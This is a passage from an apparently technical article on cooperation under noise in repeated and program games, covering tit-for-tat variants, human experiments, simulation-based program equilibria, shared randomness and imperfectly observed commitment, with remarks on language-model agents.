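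| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The limit is e = (1 − c/b)/2, or 1/3 here. Above it, even tit-for-tat, which forgives nothing, is not responsive enough to deter defection, so patient players do best by always defecting and cooperate only by accident. With lapses, the cooperation rate is also at most 1 − 1.5e, but the limit is 2/3 and cooperation declines to zero without a sudden drop. The 10 percent row corresponds to the flip rate that *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) used when strategies written by language models played one another.

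The usual formula for generosity does not account for slips. It goes back to Molander and to 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Sigmund. In the standard notation for the Prisoner's Dilemma, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P from mutual defection, while T goes to a lone defector and S to a lone cooperator. The Axelrod documentation's *Overview of past Tournaments* page gives the generosity as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). In the standard example, both expressions equal 2/3 because defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which many tournaments use, the result is 1/3.

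If an agent flips a fraction e of its actions, a generosity of 2/3 is slightly too high, because its responsiveness falls to (1 − 2e)/3, just below the 1/3 that deterrence requires. The agent's own slips weaken its threat to retaliate, so an unreliable agent has to forgive less than a reliable one, even if its partner never slips.

### Who bears the cost of a slip

When both agents forgive as much as they can, an agent's slips don't lower its own payoff. A patient player facing an agent whose responsiveness is exactly c/b gets the same average payoff whatever it does, because it loses as much to retaliation for each defection as it gains from it. In the standard example, that payoff is 3(1 − e), where e is the other agent's slip rate. If an agent that flips 10 percent of its actions meets one that never slips, the unreliable agent gets 3 and the reliable one gets 2.7. If the unreliable agent's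 owner paid to make it more reliable, only the partner's payoff would rise.

The same indifference is a weak point of generous tit-for-tat as an equilibrium. When a partner's responsiveness is exactly c/b, retaliating and cooperating give a patient player the same payoff, so the player has no positive reason to retaliate. Above c/b, the player does best to cooperate always, even after the partner has defected. Sigmund notes that tit-for-tat is for this reason not a best reply to itself, since a player whose partner has just defected would do better to cooperate and end the feud.

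In a population, retaliation can gradually disappear. Sigmund considers players who imitate whoever is doing best, with slips in every match. Tit-for-tat displaces constant defection, then gives way to unconditional cooperation, which gives way to constant defection again. In the 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, which started with many random policies that responded only to the other player's last move, near-constant defectors took over first. Players close to tit-for-tat then displaced the defectors, which generous players could not have done on their own, and generous tit-for-tat finally took over.

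### What patience changes

So far the players have valued all rounds equally. Now suppose that after each round another follows with probability w, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Retaliation then comes only with probability w, and the incentive condition becomes

w(1 − 2e)(1 − g) ≥ c/b.

The factor w has the same effect if the game never ends but players discount the future. The standard example can withstand a flip rate of up to about 0.31 when w = 7/8, or eight rounds on average, and up to about 0.17 when w = 1/2.

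Patience does not reduce the loss from slips when players use the most forgiving policy that deters defection. More patient players can forgive more, but more of the retaliation that follows a slip counts towards their payoff, and the two effects cancel exactly. If each round is weighted by the probability that the game reaches it, the average shortfall in cooperation is e/(1 − wρ). This policy has wρ = c/b, so the shortfall is 1.5e in the standard example for any w that allows cooperation at all. To deter defection, a player who remembers only the last round must answer every defection, accidental or not, with a punishment worth at least c.

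### Win-stay, lose-shift and contrition

Policies that depend on the player's own last action can end a feud sooner. One is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. A player repeats its last action if it got one of the two higher payoffs and switches if it got one of the two lower ones, so it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. If both players use this policy and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

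A slip thus leads to three defections, the accident itself and one by each player in the next round. With flips, the long-run cooperation rate is 1 − e − 2e(1 − e)(1 − 2e), which is 0.97 at a slip rate of 1 percent. This is much better than tit-for-tat but slightly worse than the most generous version of it. Deterrence is also weaker, because a defector loses only b − c = 2 from a single round of mutual defection. For patient players, the policy is an equilibrium only if (1 − 2e)² is at least c/(b − c). In the standard example, this condition fails above a slip rate of about 15 percent, less than half the limit for tit-for-tat.

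Nowak and Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) that this policy did unexpectedly well in long evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection. Part of its strength is that it holds back unconditional cooperators, whose spread would make it easier for defectors to invade. If it defects against an unconditional cooperator by accident, it gets a payoff of 4 and keeps defecting until another error occurs.

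Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against a constant defector because it cooperates in every second round, which gives it an average payoff of 0.5 and the defector 2.5. Sigmund calculates how often each policy would appear in a population of 100 in which players imitate successful policies and very rarely try a new one. If the benefit of cooperation is two and a half times its cost and the alternatives are constant cooperation and constant defection, 80 percent of players defect. Adding tit-for-tat raises the share of win-stay, lose-shift to 50 percent.

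Win-stay, lose-shift also works well only if the two players move at the same time. If they take turns, one accidental defection starts a cycle in which each player defects twice and cooperates once. Sigmund finds that only one in three later errors ends the cycle. In the standard example, the long-run payoff is 2, no better than tit-for-tat's. Generous tit-for-tat does equally well whether the players move together or in turn.

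Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of who is to blame. Both players start in good standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting against a partner who is in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. A player using this policy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. After an accidental defection, the player who slipped cooperates and accepts one defection in return, and then both cooperate again.

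Under contrite tit-for-tat, a slip produces two defections, one by each player, and they share the loss equally, whereas under generous tit-for-tat the partner bears the whole loss. The player who slipped gets 4 and then 0, while the partner gets 0 and then 4, so each ends up 2 short of what two rounds of cooperation would have given them. Sigmund shows that contrite tit-for-tat is always a best reply to itself when slips are rare. In the standard example, it remains a best reply to itself for patient players up to a slip rate of about 35 percent. The table compares the policies when both players use the same one.

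| Policy | Cooperation at e = 0.01 | Cooperation at e = 0.1 | Slip rate above which extra defection pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Most generous tit-for-tat | 0.985 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

Contrition requires the players to agree on what happened. If one misreads the other's action, each can believe that only it is in good standing, and both then defect indefinitely, believing they are justified. An agent that slips without noticing causes the same kind of disagreement. The players also have to keep track of standing from the beginning, because the last few rounds of a long run of mutual defection look the same whoever started it.

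In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift in noisy tournaments and simulations. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They judged win-stay, lose-shift not robust. This is compatible with its success in the 1993 simulations, where its opponents evolved alongside it and policies that could exploit it might die out before it became common.

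### People who know that actions can fail

The most informative experiment on slips of this kind had human players. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), recruited 384 people at Harvard to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and when it ended the players changed partners. In the main treatments, the computer switched each chosen action to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had switched their own action. They saw what their partner had done, but not what the partner had intended.

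The treatments differed in the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, which is 3 in the standard example. The next table gives results from the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience. Forgiveness here means returning to cooperation after punishing a partner.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation overall | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 15% |
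| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 19% |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium. The incentive condition for tit-for-tat narrowly fails there, since w(1 − 2e) is 0.656 and c/b is 0.667. The condition holds at the other three ratios, where people cooperated much more but still fell well short of the 75 to 83 percent that the most generous tit-for-tat would have achieved. An error rate of 1/16 did no measurable harm compared with no errors, but a rate of 1/8 reduced cooperation substantially.

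People responded to the errors by becoming slower to punish. At a ratio of 4, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 percent of the time when there were no errors, 77 percent at an error rate of 1/16 and 66 percent at 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. Their most common cooperative policies punished only after two or three defections. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute most of this leniency to people remembering earlier rounds, rather than forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat does. They found no sign that anybody used win-stay, lose-shift, even at the ratio of 4, where it was an equilibrium.

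The lenient policies also scored well. At a ratio of 4, a player who punished only after two defections in a row, a policy known as tit-for-two-tats, had an expected score of 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 25.4 for win-stay, lose-shift, and 21.0 for constant defection. Yet an estimated 23 percent of players always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating and so never found out that it earned more.

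Players can exploit a policy that overlooks single defections through the deliberate defection discussed earlier. In the standard example, a player facing tit-for-two-tats can defect every other round without being punished, and gets 3.5 on average while its partner gets 1.5. So tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any treatment. But players hardly ever exploited it, and at a ratio of 4 the best exploitative policy considered would have earned only 0.2 percent more than the best cooperative one. The success of leniency in this experiment therefore depended partly on who was playing. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

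### What patient players could achieve

Better results are possible in theory. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for repeated games with public monitoring, in which all players see the same imperfect signal of what each has done. If the signal distinguishes one player's deviations from another's, sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against the others' worst punishment. Fudenberg and colleagues note that games like the one in their experiment meet these conditions, because both players see the executed actions.

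In the standard example, the players can both get at most 3 − 2e, by always intending to cooperate. At a slip rate of 10 percent, that is 2.8. By the theorem, sufficiently patient players can get almost that much in equilibrium, compared with 2.7 for the most generous tit-for-tat. They can avoid nearly all of the loss from retaliation, but not the loss from the slips themselves. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, as in other folk theorems.

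To benefit from patience, players have to judge a longer record. Suppose an agent slips 1 percent of the time and its partner reviews its actions in blocks of 1,000 rounds, punishing only if it finds more than 20 defections. An honest agent makes about 10 slips per block and exceeds the limit less than twice in a thousand blocks. A dishonest one can add about 10 deliberate defections per block, or 1 percent of rounds. In blocks of 100,000 rounds, the slip rate varies less, so a margin of 0.1 percent is enough. But a punishment that may come 100,000 rounds later deters only a very patient agent, and agents that meet just a few dozen times cannot use such a test.

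Cooperation is harder to sustain when monitoring is private, meaning that each player gets its own signal and does not know what the other saw. Suppose two agents both have a policy of cooperating and punishing defection, and one receives a signal that its partner has defected. Since the partner's policy is to cooperate, the signal is probably false. The partner would see a punishment as an unprovoked defection and retaliate, so the agent may do better to ignore the signal. But if agents ignore such signals, nothing deters defection. Public monitoring avoids this problem because both players see the same signal and know that a punishment is due, whether or not anyone defected.

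In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki constructed equilibria for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither player has to guess what the other has seen. Each player's policy leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every possible history. They proved a folk theorem for patient players whose private signals are sufficiently accurate. Generous tit-for-tat at its highest generosity creates the same indifference. In the standard example, its cooperation rate falls about 1.5e short of full cooperation if players take the opposite of their intended action at a small rate e, but only about e/2 short if they misread actions at that rate, because a misreading is not itself a defection. Greater patience does not reduce this loss either.

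People seem to find private monitoring difficult as well. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) ran an experiment in which the computer always carried out the chosen actions, but players had to infer their partner's action from randomly perturbed payoffs. The ratio of benefit to cost was about 2.9, and the game continued with probability 0.9. When both players cooperated, about 27 percent of the payoffs they received could also have come from a partner's defection. Players cooperated less than in a treatment without noise, where they mostly used tit-for-tat, and turned more to constant defection and Grim. By contrast, errors made people more lenient in the Harvard experiment, where players saw their partners' actions and were unsure only of the intentions behind them.

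## Programs that simulate each other

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last action, so it needs a previous round. A single-round program game has none, but a program can instead run the opponent's program and copy the result. This gives the opponent's owner good reason to cooperate, as long as only one side does it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever produces an action. Duclaux and colleagues concentrated on proof-based programs because of this problem.

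*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a random choice to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. Its program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with probability ε, called the grounding probability. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's action. This is the random program that cooperates with the proof-based programs described earlier.

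Suppose that A and B both submit it with ε = 0.1. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.1. One run of A's program might go like this:

1. A's program draws 0.63, so it runs B's program.
2. The simulated B draws 0.41, so it runs A's program.
3. This simulated A draws 0.07 and cooperates.
4. The simulated B copies that and cooperates, and so does A's real program.

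B's real program runs a separate chain of simulations with its own random numbers. Every chain starts from an act of cooperation and passes it up to the real program, so both players cooperate. A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulated runs on average, which is 9 here and close to 1/ε when ε is small.

Programs that simulate each other don't need matching texts and don't have to prove anything. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that they can therefore deal with opponents that are hard to analyse, such as large neural networks.

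If an owner switches to constant defection, the other program still cooperates with probability ε, so the owner's expected payoff is 1 + 3ε instead of 3. The program's responsiveness is 1 − ε, which is why ε can be at most 2/3 in the standard example. Grounding makes a program deliberately unreliable, and too much of it removes the other owner's incentive to cooperate. The owners can choose different values of ε. Oesterheld states that any two values up to 2/3 give a cooperative equilibrium, and that one of them can be zero.

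The program also responds in proportion to small deviations, with no threshold at which cooperation collapses. If an opponent defects 5 percent of the time, it also defects in 5 percent of the simulations, so the program's cooperation rate falls by slightly less than 5 percentage points when ε is small.

### When the simulated runs slip too

Suppose first that only the real action can flip, for example because a payment fails after the program issues it. All the simulations still end in cooperation, so each agent cooperates with probability 1 − e, whatever the value of ε.

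The result is very different if every simulated run can also flip. A flip anywhere in the chain turns cooperation into defection, which the later runs copy until another flip reverses it. The chain works like a noisy repeated game, and the cooperation rate follows the formula for generous tit-for-tat with ε in place of g. If both e and ε are 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average, including the real one, and contains one flip on average, so the cooperation rate is only about 66 percent. The table gives calculations for the standard example with a 1 percent chance of a flip in every run. The last column shows what a constant defector would earn against the program if there were no flips.

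| ε | Average number of simulated runs | Cooperation rate | Payoff to each program | Payoff to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 66% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 92% | 2.83 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 2.96 | 2.5 |

Without slips, each program would get 3 in every row, and the smallest ε would look best because it loses least to a defector. With slips, a small ε lowers their payoffs because it makes the chain long. Cooperation depends mainly on how large ε is compared with e. If they are equal and small, the programs cooperate about two thirds of the time. Lapses do more damage than slips, as they do between tit-for-tat players, and reduce cooperation to about 50 percent at e = ε = 0.01.

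With flips in every run, the upper limit on ε equals the earlier limit on generosity, so it falls from 2/3 to about 0.66 at a flip rate of 1 percent. An owner who expects only strategic opponents should choose a value near this limit. But at ε = 0.5 the program gets only 0.5 against a constant defector, so an owner who expects many careless or hostile opponents might choose a smaller ε, accepting more damage from slips to avoid being exploited.

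If the agents are language models, the simulated runs probably slip about as often as the real ones, since the same model produces both. The simulation can also be inaccurate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters", which infer what the opponent's code means instead of proving things about it. Such an interpreter can misclassify a perfectly reliable cooperator as a defector. If no agent ever slips but each simulation gives the wrong result 1 percent of the time, two programs with ε = 0.01 cooperate only 67 percent of the time.

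### Long chains and time limits

Filan remarked that the chain of simulations seems wasteful, since the programs only pass the same answer along. Oesterheld agreed and said that a clever compiler could recognise what the two programs are doing and have them cooperate without running the simulations. This would also remove any errors in the simulated runs. It works only if the compiler can analyse both programs, which is unlikely if one of them is a language model.

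A time limit is simpler but introduces lapses. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. A limit of 300 nested runs would cut off about 5 percent of chains with ε = 0.01 and practically none with ε = 0.1. A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. This limits the total computation, but a program still needs a rule for what to do when its steps run out.

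The post's two programs are designed to avoid nested simulations. The first runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. An opponent can easily defeat this by recognising the test and cooperating only there. The second edits the opponent's code so that every simulation of the tester returns cooperation, then checks whether the edited code can still defect. It fails to recognise even a copy of itself as cooperative. It would also reject an honest program whose code includes a small chance of error, because that program could still defect after the edit.

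### Why three players are harder

Oesterheld's method also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs. With probability ε the program takes the strategy's first-round action, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated action as the strategy would. The program inherits the strategy's properties, including how far an opponent can exploit it. But the method works only for strategies that depend on just the opponent's last action. This rules out Grim, which needs the whole history, and win-stay, lose-shift, which also needs the player's own last action.

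The restriction exists because a program that starts more than one simulation may never finish. If each of three players simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is greater than one, so new runs start faster than old ones stop. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9 when ε = 0.1.

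In some games a single simulation is enough. One example is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives everyone 1 or keeps 2. If each program simulates one of the others at random and copies it, this is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to know who defected first, because defection punishes everybody.

Cooper and colleagues designed a game in which it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each player 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or punish one of the other two by transferring 3 from it to the other. If player 1 does nothing and the others cooperate, everyone gets 6.

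If player 2 or 3 defects, it gains 5. It loses 3 if the other one defects in response and another 3 if player 1 punishes it, so it takes both punishments to deter it. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds that it defects, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. If player 1 guesses wrong, it takes 3 from the innocent player and gives it to the guilty one. Cooper and colleagues show that no choice of simulation probabilities solves this problem.

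### Stopping all simulations together

The solution makes all the simulations stop at the same point. Each program receives a long list of random numbers as input and passes part of it to the programs it simulates. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04.

1. The first number below 0.1 is the third, so the program will simulate two rounds before it acts.
2. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting at 0.04. They act at once, and their actions make up the first round.
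3. It runs them all again on the list starting at 0.35. Each works out what happened in the first round and responds, which gives the second round.
4. It then chooses its real action in response to both rounds.

A simulated program cannot detect that earlier numbers are missing from its list, so it cannot determine whether its action is real. Similarly, players in a repeated game may not know which round will be the last. Because a program can now reconstruct the whole simulated history, it can use any repeated-game strategy, including Grim and win-stay, lose-shift.

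If all the real programs receive the same list, they reconstruct the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. If ε is small enough, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players can reach, including those that require joint randomisation, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. All three players can therefore cooperate in the three-player game.

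The new programs finish with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite if at least two of them use an ε below 1/2, because they repeat the same simulations many times. There is only one distinct simulation per player and round, so a program that stores the results finishes in reasonable time. With three players and ε = 0.01, it needs about 300 simulations on average. If simulated actions are subject to random slips, repeating a simulation might give a different answer, so storing the result also keeps the simulated players from responding to different histories.

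The shared list could come from a trusted third party or from the owners themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each owner put a random string in its program, and that the programs combine the strings to generate the list. No owner can bias the result if the others choose their strings at random. But a finite string implies a last possible round, in which a program could safely defect because it could not be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that finding this round would take too much computation if the strings are long, but they leave the question open.

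If owners choose different values of ε, the programs still finish, but Oesterheld told Filan that they no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game.

Slips drawn from the shared list are fairly easy to handle because every program finds the same slips in the simulated history, so they can all agree on whom to punish or forgive, as with public monitoring. Private randomness is harder to handle. The folk theorem's programs can detect when a simulated program has used private random numbers, and the equilibria in the proof punish this, whatever action results. A language model that samples its words privately would therefore be punished every time, even if it slipped only once in a hundred runs. Oesterheld conceded to Filan that some games may not require such strictness, because private randomness does little harm in them.

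### Punishers who see different simulations

Without a shared list, each program has to use its own, which it also gives to every program it simulates. All the programs in its simulation therefore respond to the same history. But the other real programs use different lists and reconstruct different histories. One program may find a defector and join its simulated allies in punishing it, while a real ally finds only cooperation and does nothing.

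Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates to illustrate this limitation. If all cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation because the two victims of a defection always hire lawyers together.

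Now suppose each program has its own list and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. In each of the other two programs' simulations, pirate 1 then either always defects or always cooperates. It always defects with probability 3/4, independently of what it does in the other program's simulations and of what it really does. If both programs respond to defection by hiring a lawyer, they do so together only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 gets about 10.66. Either way, it gets more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

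Rare defection is even harder to punish with lawyers. If pirate 1 defects 5 percent of the time, the other two both hire lawyers in only 0.25 percent of games. Pirate 1 then gets 10.197, almost the 10.2 it would get without punishment. Responding with defection would deter this, since either pirate can punish pirate 1 that way alone. Pirate 1's payoff would drop to about 9.3. But that response fails against a pirate who defects most of the time.

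A pirate who defects by accident 5 percent of the time looks the same in the simulations as one who defects deliberately at that rate, and gets the same payoffs. If the others respond leniently to accidents, they therefore also make deliberate defection at this rate profitable. If they respond harshly, 95 percent of the punishments fall on games in which the accident-prone pirate really cooperates, because slips in the simulation are independent of slips in the real action. In the standard example, the timing of punishments doesn't affect average payoffs, because each player's action adds the same amount to the other's payoff whatever the other does. It matters among the pirates because one lawyer is useless without the other.

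More elaborate simulations do not make full cooperation possible among the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness. Their definition of such programs also excludes those that pass on information about the text of the code and those that refuse to finish as a punishment. The proof depends on how deep each program's simulations go, because a program can detect only deviations that occur at a shallower depth than its own.

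1. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three quarters of the time. Pirate 1 could defect whenever its program reaches depth d or more.
2. The others cannot deter this by defecting, because 14 pieces three quarters of the time is already worth 10.5. They have to use lawyers, and this works only if pirate 2's program reaches depth d + 1 at least three quarters of the time.
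3. But then pirate 2 could defect at depth d + 1 or more. To deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth d + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of d.

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain the same outcome because they compare texts, and every program gets the same result from the comparison. Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can achieve without shared randomness.

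### Where private randomness does less harm

The folk theorem still holds with private lists if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Punishments then add up even if they don't coincide. The standard example and the game with players 1, 2 and 3 both have this property. In the three-player game, each player can respond to whoever defected first in its simulated history, and full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

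Such unforgiving policies are vulnerable to lapses inside the simulations. If players 2 and 3 each lapse in 1 percent of simulated rounds, each program finds a history without defection about 91 percent of the time when ε is close to 1/6, but only about a third of the time when ε = 0.01. In the remaining cases, it punishes a player for a lapse that happened only in a simulation.

Programs can also avoid the problem by disclosing the probabilities with which they act. Cooper and colleagues attribute this approach to DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), whose programs also use a shared random device to stop at the same depth. If a program discloses that it defects 5 percent of the time, all the others can rely on that figure and coordinate their responses. Disclosing the rate of accidental slips, however, would require the agent's owner to know that rate and report it honestly.

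If only one side needs to simulate, it can measure the rate itself. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles, and player 2 either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1 runs one simulation and sends the money only if player 2 is fair in it. Player 2 can then gain by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average instead of the $2 it would get by always being fair. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 is fair in both, player 2 earns the most by always being fair. The simulations always finish because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

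This rule penalizes honest slips. If player 2 means to be fair but slips 5 percent of the time, player 1 refuses to send the money in nearly 10 percent of cases after two simulations, and would refuse in 64 percent if it required fairness in all of twenty. Player 1 would do better to run many simulations and tolerate some greedy runs. In 1,000 runs, an agent with a 5 percent slip rate is almost always greedy between 30 and 70 times, so a threshold of 93 percent fair runs would rarely reject it. Player 2 could still be greedy on purpose, as long as its total, including slips, stayed within roughly 7 percent. Sending the money would still be the better choice for player 1, because that holds whenever player 2 is fair at least three quarters of the time.

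## When the other side's policy is seen imperfectly

An agent can carry out its policy perfectly while the other side sees only imperfect evidence of that policy, such as a test result or the name of the model the agent runs on. This noise does no direct harm, since every agent still follows its policy. But it makes others' responses depend less on the policy an owner chooses, which weakens the owner's incentive to choose a cooperative one.

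### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) examines whether moving first is still an advantage if the second mover sees the first move with slight errors. Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose between two actions, here called X and Y. The leader's payoff comes first.

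| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays X | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays Y | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from playing Y than from playing X. If both move at once, the leader therefore plays Y, the follower's best response is also Y, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can play X, the follower's best response is also X, and the leader gets 5. Playing X lowers the leader's payoff by 1, but the follower playing X raises it by 2, so committing to X is worthwhile if the follower's responsiveness is at least 1/2.

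Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. A follower who acted on it would have a responsiveness of 0.98, far more than necessary. But if the leader's policy is to play X and the follower knows this, a signal of Y must be an error, and the follower does best to play X anyway. Once the follower ignores the signal, the leader gains 1 by switching to Y. The only equilibrium without randomization is therefore the one in which both play Y. Bagwell shows more generally that if the follower always has a single best reply, even the slightest noise leaves no pure equilibria except those of the game in which both move at once. The same difficulty arises in repeated games with private monitoring, where a player who expects cooperation takes a signal of defection for a mistake.

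Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding randomization. In the example, the leader can play X with probability 0.99 and Y with probability 0.01. A signal of Y is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent about how to respond. If it responds with Y 51 percent of the time, the leader is indifferent too, and neither has a reason to change. The leader gets 4.99, almost the full value of the commitment. Turocy shows that an equilibrium of this type exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. The leader gets 4.5 at that limit and only 4 if the signal is less accurate.

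Accidental slips by the leader give the follower a reason to take the signal seriously, just as playing Y on purpose some of the time does. Suppose the leader intends to play X but flips 5 percent of its actions, while the signal is still wrong 1 percent of the time. A signal of Y is now correct in 84 percent of cases, so the follower acts on it. The leader then does best to keep intending X, and gets 4.93 without deliberate randomization. This works whenever the leader slips more often than the signal is wrong and the signal is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, mention a 1996 model by Adolph that combines the two kinds of error, and its result also depends on whether the signal's errors are rare compared with the slips.

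Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with 120 students, who played a similar game for five rounds with a new partner each time. When the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time, 13 of 20 leaders committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10 percent of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed mainly to boredom. In the pure equilibrium of the noisy games, no leaders would commit themselves, while in the mixed equilibrium 99 percent would at the lower error rate and 90 percent at the higher.

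A cost of observing the other side can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that even a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all, because a follower who already expects a certain action won't pay to check it. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in a contest model where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. An agent that must use computation to read a counterpart's long prompt faces this kind of cost, and may skip the reading if it is confident of what the prompt contains.

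### One number for how similar two policies are

Bagwell's follower can disregard the signal because it decides after seeing it, whereas an owner who submits a program decides beforehand how the program will react, even if the signal is probably wrong. This makes cooperation possible with very little information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each policy receives a single noisy number for how different the two policies are. It cooperates if the number is no higher than a cutoff its owner chose, and defects otherwise.

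For policies this simple, the difference is the gap between the two cutoffs. In the paper's example, each side sees this gap plus a separate random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both cutoffs are 1, the gap is 0, so neither side sees a number above 1 and both policies always cooperate. The table shows what one owner gets in the standard example by choosing a different cutoff while the other owner's stays at 1.

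| Own cutoff | Own cooperation rate | Other side's cooperation rate | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

An owner who lowers the cutoff by 0.1 makes its own policy defect 20 percent of the time, because the cutoff is lower and the observed difference is also greater. The other policy faces the same increase in the observed difference, but its cutoff is unchanged, so it defects only 10 percent of the time. Its responsiveness is therefore 1/2, which is above the required 1/3, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. Any other cutoff between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both owners choose it. If both choose 0.6, for example, both policies cooperate 60 percent of the time and each owner gets 2.2. Cutoffs of 0 or less give mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

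If execution errors flip each action with probability e after the policy has chosen it, all payoff differences shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2e. The best cutoff therefore stays the same for any e below 1/2, and each owner gets 3 − 2e. Noise in the observed number, by contrast, determines how much an owner loses by choosing a less cooperative policy.

In this model, the amount of noise does not affect how much cooperation is possible. If the random number ranges from 0 to 10 instead, the owners can choose cutoffs of 10 and cooperate just as fully. The shape of the noise does matter, as Oesterheld and colleagues show for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player a benefit, G, of only 2, compared with 3 in the standard example. This lower benefit raises the required responsiveness to 1/2. If the noise has a single peak and no part of the range is impossible, as with a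 normal distribution, two cutoffs form an equilibrium only if they are equal and no higher than the peak.

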